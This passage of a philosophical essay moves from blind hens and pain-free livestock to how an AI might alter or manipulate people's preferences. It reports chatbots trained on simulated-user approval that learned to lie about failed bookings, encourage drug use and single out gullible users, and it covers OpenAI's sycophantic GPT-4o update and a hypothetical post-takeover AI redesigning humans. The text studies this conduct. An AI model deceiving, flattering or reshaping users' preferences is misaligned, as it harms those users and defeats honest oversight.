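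In his 1983 thesis, *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens*, Ali reported that the blind hens laid 12.7 per cent more eggs. They took about 44 grams less feed a day from the trough but gained as much weight. Crowding and flock size affected them less, they had better feathers, and Ali saw some signs that they were under less stress. In 1985 he and Kimberly Cheng suggested exploring the use of the mutation in caged laying hens. The main drawback they found was that blind males had trouble mating.

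Researchers at the University of Guelph later worked with a different blind strain, Smokey Joe. These hens also started laying earlier and produced more eggs per cycle, according to The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007). But Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* reports that the researchers had to replace the usual nipple drinkers with cups the birds could find, and that the blind birds adapted better when they had sighted birds to follow.

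Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, reported less encouraging results. They raised blind and sighted chicks from the same parents, using a third mutation, and took care that the blind chicks found their food. At six weeks the blind chicks were still 7.4 per cent lighter, and they stayed about 43 centimetres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 28 for sighted chicks. They walked in circles, pecked at the air, and bumped into walls and other birds. In a later experiment that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30 per cent of the blind birds died, compared with 4 per cent of the sighted ones.

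Collins and colleagues also separated each chick from its companions for two minutes at a time. The blind chicks seemed less distressed, probably because they were less aware of the other birds to begin with. Someone who measured only distress would count that as an improvement.

The studies used different mutations, so they don't contradict each other outright. Ali and Cheng started with hens that were already 20 weeks old, which left out any chicks that had starved soon after hatching. Their sighted hens were also pecking each other badly, so blindness may only have been what Collins and colleagues call "the lesser of two evils". Blind hens probably have worse lives than sighted hens on a decent farm, though they might have better lives on a bad enough one.

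When Sandøe and colleagues wrote, no commercial breeder had adopted blind hens. The deaths and the mating problems are reason enough for a breeder to avoid them, so the lack of adoption doesn't show that people's slight concern for hens prevented it. Farmers have also long used a milder form of the same remedy, keeping hens and turkeys in very dim light to reduce pecking and cannibalism.

### Thompson's blind chicken problem

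The philosopher Paul Thompson used the hens to pose a puzzle. He described it on American radio in 2001, in remarks reprinted in his slides *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, and named it the blind chicken problem in 2008. If what matters is how each bird is doing, and blind birds mind crowding less, then keeping blind birds would be more humane. Yet almost everybody he asked thought that would be horrendous.

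Philosophers call this kind of change disenhancement, which means removing an ability so that an animal suffers less. The puzzle remains even if blind hens aren't better off, because we can imagine another change that would make them better off.

Thompson's slides sort measures of animal welfare into those concerning animals' bodies, such as deaths, disease and physical stress; their minds, such as pain and discomfort; and their natures, including whether they can move about and do what their species normally does. If Ali was right, blind hens do better on measures of body and mind. Whether they do worse on measures of their nature depends on whether lacking an ability matters to a hen that never misses it.

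Philosophers' theories of human welfare divide in much the same way. A hedonist would favour blindness if it left hens with a better balance of pleasure over pain. Sandøe and colleagues note that a desire theory might be even more permissive. A hedonist at least counts the loss of the pleasure a hen would have had from pecking in the litter, whereas on a desire theory a hen who never wants to peck has lost nothing. Only a theory that values the ability for its own sake gives a direct reason to object.

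### Pain that an animal doesn't mind

Shriver (2009) went further in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, arguing that farmers should use animals engineered to detect injuries without suffering from them. He would rather people gave up factory-farmed meat, but he saw no reason to expect that they would. Americans ate 222 pounds of meat each in 2007, up from 190 in 1975.

His proposal relies on a distinction between two parts of pain. The sensory part is the pain's location, strength, and quality, such as sharp or burning. The affective part is the unpleasantness, or how much the animal minds. The sensory part depends mostly on the somatosensory cortex, and the affective part mostly on the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula.

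Brain damage can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness in people. One patient with an injured somatosensory cortex felt something vaguely unpleasant but couldn't say where it was or what it was like. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and people on morphine say something similar.

Animals can't report whether pain bothers them, so researchers look at which places they avoid. When experimenters hurt rats' sensitive paws in a dark chamber, the rats come to prefer a light one. Rats with a damaged anterior cingulate still pull their paws away, but they don't come to prefer the light chamber.

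Two experiments on mice suggested that genetic changes might have the same effect. Feng Wei and colleagues removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, that help strengthen connections between neurons in the anterior cingulate. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate, but when a paw was injected with formalin, an irritant, they licked it far less than normal mice did over the next few hours. The licking returned when the researchers injected the anterior cingulate with a drug that partly replaced the enzymes' function. Another team removed a molecule called P311. Their mice responded normally to heat and pressure but didn't learn to avoid the place where formalin had hurt them.

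The human cases are good evidence that pain has separable parts, but the mice are weaker evidence that anyone could breed a pig that doesn't suffer. Wei's change reduced only lasting pain, as Shriver acknowledges. The P311 mice may have suffered as much as ever but been unable to connect their suffering with the place, which would lead to the same behavior. Kazez (2009), in *Knock Out Meat*, doubts that everything bad about pain lies in the affective part.

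Animals would still need to detect injuries. *Painless Meat*, a blog post about the proposal, quotes a report on six children in Pakistan who had never felt pain because they had a mutation, and who all had bruises and cuts. Shriver hopes to avoid this by leaving the sensory part of pain intact, though he expects that his animals might be worse at learning what to avoid. He thinks this would matter less for sows and veal calves in small pens, which have few ways to hurt themselves. But animals that need a small pen to stay safe would be hard to move to a better farm later.

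The anterior cingulate also does more than make pain unpleasant. When researchers destroy it, mother mammals stop responding to the cries of their young. Shriver mentions this alongside the distress dairy cows show when farmers take away their calves, which happens about once a year. A cow who no longer cared about her calf would suffer less, but most people would think she had also lost something valuable.

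### What gene editing has achieved

Gene editing for welfare has so far been more modest. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2023) reports that by 2023 researchers had created hornless cows, heat-tolerant cows, chickens resistant to bird flu, and pigs resistant to PRRS, a common and devastating virus. The Cattle Site's *Gene editing could rid sheep of problematic long tails* (2023) describes a Washington State University team's work on sheep whose tails farmers wouldn't need to dock. The United States had approved two gene-edited animals for human consumption by then, according to YourGenome's *Genomic conversations*.

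Monsó and Hintze add in *For their own good?* that some researchers have modified animals so they don't feel chronic pain. Nobody has a way to remove every unpleasant feeling, and the edits closest to use on farms mostly target particular diseases or painful procedures.

A pig that can't catch a virus is better off on any farm. A hornless cow benefits mainly because farmers would otherwise burn or cut off her horns. A blind hen benefits only while she lives among hens that would peck her, so the case for blinding her depends on the farm staying as it is. Ansieta (2026), in *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals*, reports on a study in four European countries where public acceptance of genome editing depended on clear benefits to the animals, along with fairness, transparency and trust.

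### Changing the animal or changing the farm

Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote about farm animals for decades, called an animal's nature its telos. He thought people should respect the interests that follow from that nature, but wrote that "telos is not sacred". He saw no moral problem with changing an animal's nature if the change would make it happier without endangering anyone else. His principle of conservation of welfare requires that engineered animals be no worse off than their parent stock would have been without the engineering.

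The principle sounds protective, but what it permits depends on where the animals live. Suppose hens have these welfare scores, which are invented:

| | Crowded shed | Spacious farm |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted hens | 3 | 8 |
| Blind hens | 4 | 5 |

Rollin's principle allows blind hens in the shed, where they score one point higher than sighted hens, but not on the spacious farm, where they score three points lower. So a farmer who chooses the shed also makes it permissible to keep blind hens.

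John Webster, who writes on farm animal welfare, thinks it is a mistake to care only about how animals feel. He says a stall that prevents a sow from behaving normally insults her telos, or nature, even if nobody can show that she is stressed. Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen bred to be blind has the telos of a blind hen, so breeding her that way does not disrespect it. She has not lost her sight either, because she never had any. Appeals to animal rights face the same difficulty, since before conception there is no hen whose rights a breeder could violate.

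Someone could still hold that it is bad for any hen to lack an ability her ancestors had, even if she never notices. Sandøe and colleagues find that writers who appeal to integrity rarely defend this claim. Thompson considers another explanation of people's disgust, that the wrong lies in the character of someone who would do anything to protect profits. That may be a fair criticism of a company, but it is no reason to think the hen is worse off.

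A more practical objection is that disenhancement excuses bad farms. *Letters on Shriver* (Kazez 2010) reprints a newspaper letter predicting that barbaric treatment would become acceptable once animals no longer felt it. Shriver concedes that people might become more careless or cruel. In the table, moving hens out of the shed would gain sighted birds five points but blind birds only one, so reformers could have much less incentive to move blind birds.

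Monsó and Hintze agree that animals without unpleasant feelings would be better off than animals on today's farms, but they call this a poor solution. They suspect that such animals would lose some pleasures too. For example, absorption in a skilled activity seems to need a challenge that could have been frustrating. They would rather spend the research money on better surroundings. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) discusses one intermediate option, selective breeding to help birds cope with the social conflicts that come with alternative housing, without blinding them.

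Shriver answers that animals on today's farms gain nothing from these scruples. If people will go on eating meat regardless, he argues, animals' rights will be violated either way, and the choice is whether the animals also suffer. Sandøe and colleagues likewise put the burden of proof on those who object to a change that really helps. They accept that a reform can be worth refusing if it blocks a better one, but only if the better one is likely to happen.

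This is a strong reply if the farms can't change, and the dispute is largely about whether they can. In *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare*, Shriver and McConnachie (2018) still prefer modifying the animals to keeping present conditions, but they think the strongest argument against modification is that there are alternatives. Pain-free pigs would be unnecessary if plant-based or cultured meat soon replaced factory farming.

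### From livestock to people

Suppose an AI keeps people in a habitat that is too small for them because it wants the rest of the space for other projects. The people are restless and unhappy, which is bad by the AI's own standard. The AI could enlarge the habitat, or it could alter people so that they no longer want to go anywhere. If altering them takes fewer resources, the AI has the same reason to do it as a farmer has to choose blind hens over a bigger farm. In both cases, welfare improves by the measure being used, even though the surroundings stay the same.

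People can object, make plans and form their own idea of a good life, which weakens the analogy with hens. A farmer has to guess whether hens mind being blind, while an AI could ask people, and one that gave weight to their answers would not treat them like livestock. Redesigning people is also a greater wrong, because someone who loses the wish to travel may also lose a friendship or a project that they have worked on for years, and hens have little comparable to lose. But these differences don't protect people if the AI's standard ignores their objections. Their plans even make them more likely than hens to be redesigned, because plans take resources to carry out.

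Farms are too gloomy a comparison in one respect, because much of the suffering on them comes from farmers also wanting meat and eggs. Noema's *The Unending Quest To Build A Better Chicken* describes broiler chickens bred to be so heavy that many can't stand when fully grown. An AI that wanted people to fare well would have no reason to breed them for anything like breast meat, or to slaughter them young.

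The same difference strengthens the analogy in another way, because a farmer's need for eggs limits what the farmer can change. The hen must still eat, grow and lay, and someone has to deal with males that can't mate. An AI that needed nothing from people could remove any human ability that did not count under its standard.

Customers and the law also limit how farmers treat their animals. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky observe that pressure to treat chickens better exists only because some people with power care directly about chickens. After a takeover, the AI's slight concern for human welfare might be the only such pressure left, and the AI would favour the redesign because of that same concern.

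The best defence of disenhancement is also much weaker for an AI. Shriver can't make Americans stop eating meat, so he looks for the least bad remaining option. An AI in control of the habitat decides how big it is, so it could not truthfully claim to be unable to change people's surroundings, though it might have no interest in justifying itself.

Ali's blind hens offer some reassurance, because closer study suggests that the shortcut failed. We should not expect the same failure from a far more capable AI, which would probably notice hungry chicks and collisions and choose a redesign that worked by its own standard.

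Finally, an objection based on rights fails for hens bred blind, because they never had sight to lose, but it would apply to living people, who would lose desires and abilities they already have. An AI could avoid that objection by altering only future generations. Children born content with a small habitat would never have wanted a larger one. By Rollin's principle, the change would be permissible as long as they fared no worse than ordinary children would in the same habitat, however small the AI had made it.

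## People altered so that they approve of the alteration

If an AI made a person content with a small habitat, that person could sincerely say the change was the best thing that ever happened to them. How much that approval should count is an old problem for theories that define welfare by people's desires. Parfit (1984) approached it through the case of an addictive drug in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

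### Parfit's addict

The drug gives you a strong craving for it every morning, and you always have enough of it to satisfy the craving. A craving would become very painful if you left it unsatisfied for an hour, but otherwise neither the cravings nor the injections feel good or bad. You spend the rest of each day as you did before.

A summative theory, as Parfit calls it, adds up satisfied desires and subtracts unsatisfied ones, counting each by its strength. You would probably prefer not to be an addict, but only mildly, since the addiction burdens you with little beyond remembering to carry the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satisfying each day's craving counts for 10 and your unmet wish to be free of the drug counts for −3. Each day then adds 7, so the theory implies that 40 years of injections improve your life by about 100,000 points, a conclusion Parfit finds implausible.

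He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This excludes the cravings, but it also excludes the desire of someone in agony for the agony to end, because they would prefer not to have that desire either. The theory would then imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone.

Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. You formed those preferences with the morning cravings in mind, so the theory doesn't count the cravings again. By this measure, the drug makes your life worse.

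Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends judging how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires. He finds it hard to imagine that you could strongly want an injection of a drug, know you are getting it and go on wanting it while it happens, yet get no pleasure from it. If you do get pleasure, the drug is much like a morning coffee, and your wish to be free of it might deserve no more weight than the dislike of innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can leave behind.

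Parfit's case is easier to imagine than Heathwood allows, because in experiments on wanting and liking, an electric current made rats eat without any sign that they enjoyed the food more. Heathwood's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that Parfit never makes clear what a global preference is, because an addict can also consider each morning's injection as a whole.

### When the drug changes the global preference too

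Now suppose the drug also makes you glad to be an addict. You think of the daily injection as the centre of a good life, and you would refuse a cure. Parfit's solution relied on people preferring the drug-free life whether or not they had become addicts, but with this drug, they would stop preferring it once addicted.

For conflicts of this kind, Parfit favours the option you would be more glad of once you had chosen it. If he would be only mildly glad of a party after choosing it, but very glad of an evening at home with *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. This seems right for an evening, but the same rule could favour addiction to the stronger drug over an ordinary life. Most people are only moderately glad of their ordinary lives, and a well-designed drug could make an addict ecstatic about addiction.

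A *self-validating modification* is a change to a person that makes them approve of the change. An AI that judged welfare by people's global preferences, meaning their satisfaction with their lives as a whole, would have a reason to make such changes, even though that standard looks like the more thoughtful one.

### Five tests

Heathwood describes a case that is useful for comparing possible safeguards. An eccentric billionaire offers you a Brand-New Life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to know and a career that doesn't interest you. You won't be allowed to go home or see your family again. But a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all these things and stop missing your old life. You will end up with far more of your desires satisfied than if you had stayed.

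One test of such a change is whether the person approves of it beforehand. Most people would refuse, so the change fails the test. The test is strict, because it also rules out introducing someone to an unfamiliar cuisine that they don't want to try but would love. Approval can also depend on how a choice is described. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were the same. An AI that chose its wording carefully might get people to agree to many changes.

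The change passes a test that requires only your approval afterwards, because the pill guarantees it, but fails a test that also requires your approval beforehand, because you initially refused.

When people are altered in small steps and approve each one, the result depends on the order of the steps. If the billionaire first asked you to leave your family, you would refuse. He could instead begin by offering you something you want in return for taking a weak dose of the pill, which would make leaving seem slightly less bad. Soares made the same point about creatures that endorse each step towards a state they would have rejected at the start.

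The remaining test uses an unaltered judge. This could be an exact copy of you, made the day before the change, who watches the new life without taking the pill. The copy knows more than you did when you refused, and might find the new friends good company. But the copy still loves your family and can see that you have stopped missing them, so it would probably reject the change. Another judge might approve. Heathwood thinks you would be better off in the Brand-New Life, although he would turn it down and doesn't consider a refusal irrational.

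### Schools, clinics and childhood

Later approval may deserve some weight, even though a pill can produce it. Education, recovery from addiction and growing up also produce people who approve of how they have changed. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools set out to shape pupils' values, and that health services try to change what addicts want. Few people object to either in principle.

Here is how the tests apply to a boy who hates school and to a heroin user who refuses treatment, supposing that both are later grateful for it:

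| Test | Brand-New Life | School | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval after | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Approval before and after | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval at every small step | Passes if the billionaire chooses the steps well | Fails on many mornings | Fails during withdrawal |
| Approval by an unaltered judge | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |

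Only the unaltered judge separates the cases as most people would, but the judge does so by relying on their own values, such as a belief that literacy is good and heroin is bad. A judge from a society that kept girls out of school might conclude that educating a woman had corrupted her. An AI that could choose the judge could therefore pick one who would approve of the alteration.

We can better separate the cases by asking how likely people would be to approve if the change had been bad for them. If 90 per cent of pupils from good schools are later glad they went, compared with 30 per cent from bad schools, a former pupil's approval triples the odds that the school was good. Everyone who takes the complacency pill approves, whether their new life is good or terrible, so their approval is no evidence either way.

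People changed in ordinary ways can still disapprove of the change. Pupils often learn enough at school to criticize it, some patients regret their treatment, and plenty of adults resent how their parents raised them. When people do approve later, their approval means something because they could have disapproved. An AI that wanted meaningful approval from the people it altered would have to leave them able to disapprove, and some of them would disapprove.

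This argument works only if how well someone is doing is a separate matter from whether they approve, because it treats approval as evidence about welfare. If welfare consists in approving of one's life, the pill has provided welfare.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

People also come to accept things without anyone drugging them. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, made this the model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Buddhist who works for years to give up desires isn't forming adaptive preferences in this sense, because the Buddhist chooses the change.

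*Sour Grapes* makes this objection to utilitarians who measure welfare by satisfied wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if somebody keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. If people's preferences adapted to everything, any policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give no guidance about which to choose.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people living in poverty or under oppression, who may accept their situation and lower their expectations. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are therefore a bad basis for social policy. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She later left and now helps other battered women report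 their cases to the police.

Vasanti's story is awkward for anyone who would protect people by counting only their original preferences, because she accepted her marriage at first and stopped accepting it after much outside influence. Nussbaum can explain why Vasanti's later view deserves more weight because she has a list of central human capabilities, which she defends whether or not people currently want them. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, objects to this readiness to distrust people's choices.

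The objection is stronger when an AI is the one distrusting people's preferences. Someone who accepts that preferences can be unreliable has a reason to improve Vasanti's options and let her reconsider. An AI with its own idea of welfare could use the same premise to dismiss everyone's refusal of permanent bliss as the product of a deprived upbringing. It could also keep people in a small habitat and wait for their wants to shrink. Their contentment would then be adaptive in Elster's sense, except that the AI would have planned it.

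### Choosing on behalf of a future self

Philosophers have asked how a person should decide when the decision will change what they care about. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reviews several answers. Krister Bykvist thinks people should consider who they might become and how each of those possible selves would judge its own life. L. A. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for such decisions.

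Richard Pettigrew replies that people can take a weighted average of the values of their different selves. Suppose you now rate your old life at 8 and the Brand-New Life at 2, while the person you would become rates them at 3 and 9. If the future self gets a weight of w and the present self 1 − w, the old life scores 8 − 5w and the new one 2 + 7w, so the new life scores higher when w is more than a half. If a stronger pill made the future self rate the old life at 0 and the new one at 10, the new life would score higher when w is more than three eighths. Averaging therefore gives your present self some protection, but a skilled alterer can reduce it by strengthening the future self's preference for the new life.

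Paul, writing with Cass Sunstein, holds that nudging people is legitimate if they judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objects that manipulation could produce that judgment, and proposes that people should agree, both before and after the nudge, that it makes them better off.

### A model of preferences that an AI can influence

Carroll and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically. In the standard model of a decision-making AI, a fixed reward function scores each action in each state of the world. Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating that a person in state θ would give to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

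In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he naturally is rates being shown them at −100. Doing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the AI shows them in every one of T rounds and adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is

−100 + 100(T − 1).

After three rounds the total is 100, already more than the AI would get by leaving him alone, and it keeps growing. An AI that looked only two rounds ahead would leave him alone. But short-sightedness doesn't prevent all unwanted influence, because some of it is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks today and reduces trust later.

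Another example, adapted from Parfit, concerns Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. The AI could push him into it, and he would then hate the life. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximize, which treat Bob and Derek as follows:

| Definition | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
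| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's, as they would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not change how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
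| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever cognitive state the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Initial reward is close to Hibbard's later proposal that an AI should rate futures by the values people have now. It protects Bob, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI started, the AI would work to keep him one. Derek's case shows that even an AI that serves only a person's present values may change the person, if getting what they now want most would turn them into somebody else.

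The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A plan is unambiguously desirable if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach, its expected total reward under R_θ is at least as high as that of doing nothing. The AI picks one of these plans, after ruling out any plan for which another qualifying plan is better for at least one possible self and worse for none. This extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to every self that the AI could bring about.

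Two definitions leave both Bob and Derek alone, but only by being very cautious. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she won't feel like it. Many people would let the trainer nudge her, but the model of her case has the same numbers as Bob's. A rule that uses only those numbers and leaves Bob alone must therefore also stop the trainer from nudging Diana.

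The researchers conclude that designers must choose between doing very little and making contestable judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other fairly well without having solved the problem. Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences change as well as how well an AI satisfies them. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on good information, and that stay within limits on manipulation. This approach could distinguish Diana from Bob because it uses facts that their ratings leave out.

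The trade-off gets harsher with greater power. A personal trainer can bring about only a few versions of Diana. An AI able to rewrite brains could produce a version of her who objected to almost any plan, so unambiguous desirability would rule out almost everything except inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice. Its meaning is especially unclear after a takeover, because an AI that controls people's food, space and sunlight will influence what they want whatever it does.

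### Are contented people badly off?

Suppose an AI altered a population long ago. Everyone in it is happy and would convince any interviewer of that. They don't remember wanting anything else, and their unaltered ancestors are dead. None of them has a complaint, so if something is wrong with their situation, it must be something else.

A theory of welfare that lists goods can count some things as bad for people even if they don't mind them. Parfit's sample list of such things includes being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity. By that list, the altered population could be badly off without knowing it.

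Parfit also suggests a mixed theory, on which a good life involves having things such as knowledge and mutual love and strongly desiring them. On this theory, it would be wrong for an AI to make people adore counting blades of grass, but there would be less wrong with making bored people fall in love with mathematics. The theory therefore gives grounds for objecting to some of the lives that alteration might produce, but much weaker grounds for objecting to the alteration itself.

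Another possible answer is to judge the change by the preferences the person had before it. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum essay, imagines a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, goals and loved ones but raises their lifetime well-being. It argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who prefers to honour the attachments they have. This fits most people's reaction to the Brand-New Life. But the answer doesn't apply to anyone the AI designed before birth, because they had no earlier preferences to override, just as a hen bred blind had no sight to lose.

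### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the wrong lies in the relationship between people and the AI. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even if the machines were excellent owners. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions, even if it never does interfere. Even a kind owner's pets can run and play only because the owner allows it.

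Sparrow argues that people subject to a power are free only if they can contest its decisions and, in the end, stop it. He thinks a friendly AI would fail this test even if it interfered only for people's good and consulted them first, because nobody could overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can overthrow a government. He admits that an AI certain never to want to harm people strains the theory, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to.

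Sparrow also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. He treats it as a good sign of whether people are dominated, because he assumes they usually have an accurate sense of their relationships. Self-validating modification would make the test unreliable, since people altered to trust the AI completely would feel no fear and see no need to flatter it, even though they were entirely in its power.

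This argument explains how contented people could be wronged, but it also applies to an AI that left everyone free and unaltered on a sunlit Earth. That AI would still dominate them, because it could change its mind. Sparrow accepts this and sees it as a reason not to build such a machine. Anyone who thinks leaving people alone is much better than altering them therefore needs another reason.

A welfarist, who thinks that only how well people's lives go ultimately matters, will deny that domination is bad in itself. On this view, masters are usually dangerous because they are selfish, ignorant or changeable, and living at their mercy is frightening. Freedom from domination is valuable because it protects people from these harms, so people with a reliably kind master whom they don't fear lose nothing by lacking it. A welfarist who believes that running one's own life is part of living well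 can reject this conclusion, but a hedonist can't, so the disagreement is again about what welfare is.

Anyone unsure whether such an alteration is good for people has a practical reason to leave them unaltered. Unaltered people can choose the change later if it turns out to be good for them, while people whom an AI has made to approve of their condition will probably never ask to go back, even if the change was a mistake. But this reason matters only to someone who thinks they might be wrong about welfare. An AI that was certain of its own standard would expect waiting only to delay an improvement.

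## Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies already collect people's approval on a large scale and train AI on it. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and users of Meta's chatbot can give a message a "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a reward model to predict which answers would earn that reaction. They then trained a language model on the reward model's scores, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

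Approval of this kind is a crude standard of welfare, since it treats a conversation as good for someone if they liked it. A chatbot could do well by this standard by giving people answers they like more than they should, such as praise for a bad business plan. It could also change people so that they come to like its answers, a self-validating modification. Changing people is more worrying, because someone who has only heard too much praise can still find out that the plan was bad and complain.

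### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from user approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to write more like its best-rated answers and less like its worst-rated ones. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts, which covered four kinds of situation:

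| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | Say that the booking had succeeded |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
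| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's apparent views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

A chatbot can be expected to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users of whom only 2 per cent were likely to reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the background information didn't describe those users as gullible.

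The sensible majority did not protect the others, because a chatbot can get more approval by treating the two groups differently. Suppose, for illustration, that 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice 80 per cent of the time and of encouragement 10 per cent of the time. The other two approve of honest advice 20 per cent of the time and of encouragement 90 per cent of the time. Giving everyone honest advice gets an average approval of 78.8 per cent, and giving everyone encouragement gets 11.6 per cent. Giving each group what it prefers gets 80.2 per cent. The gain is small, but nothing in the training works against it, because the sensible users never see the bad advice and so never mark it down.

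The researchers tried two fixes. First, they mixed in ordinary safety training data, which made up as much as three quarters of the total. The therapy chatbot behaved almost as badly as before but did better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at catching the problem. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model.

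For the second fix, another AI model removed conversations it judged harmful so the chatbot would not learn from them. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This shows that a system can learn to talk about people's wellbeing while harming them. It is poor evidence that the chatbot had any view about welfare, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

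None of these users were real. Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulations are unrealistic, especially the one about smoking, but argue that a small minority of real people who reward bad advice would be enough to produce the same behavior. That is plausible, but such people might be harder to identify in real conversations, and companies usually train on several signals at once. The experiment is good evidence of what approval can teach a chatbot when nothing else restrains it.

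### The GPT-4o update

A weaker version of the same problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

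OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the user ratings.

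OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The company had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on users' approval, and giving approval too much weight was part of the cause. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

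The quick reversal is a fair point against the gloomier predictions. OpenAI noticed that its measure was misleading and went back to the old model within days. But it could recognize the mistake because it also had a written description of how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. If approval had been its only standard, it would have counted the trial as a success. Flattery is also easy to notice when every user receives it. A chatbot that misled only 2 per cent of its users, and pleased them by doing so, might draw few complaints.

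### How current models behave

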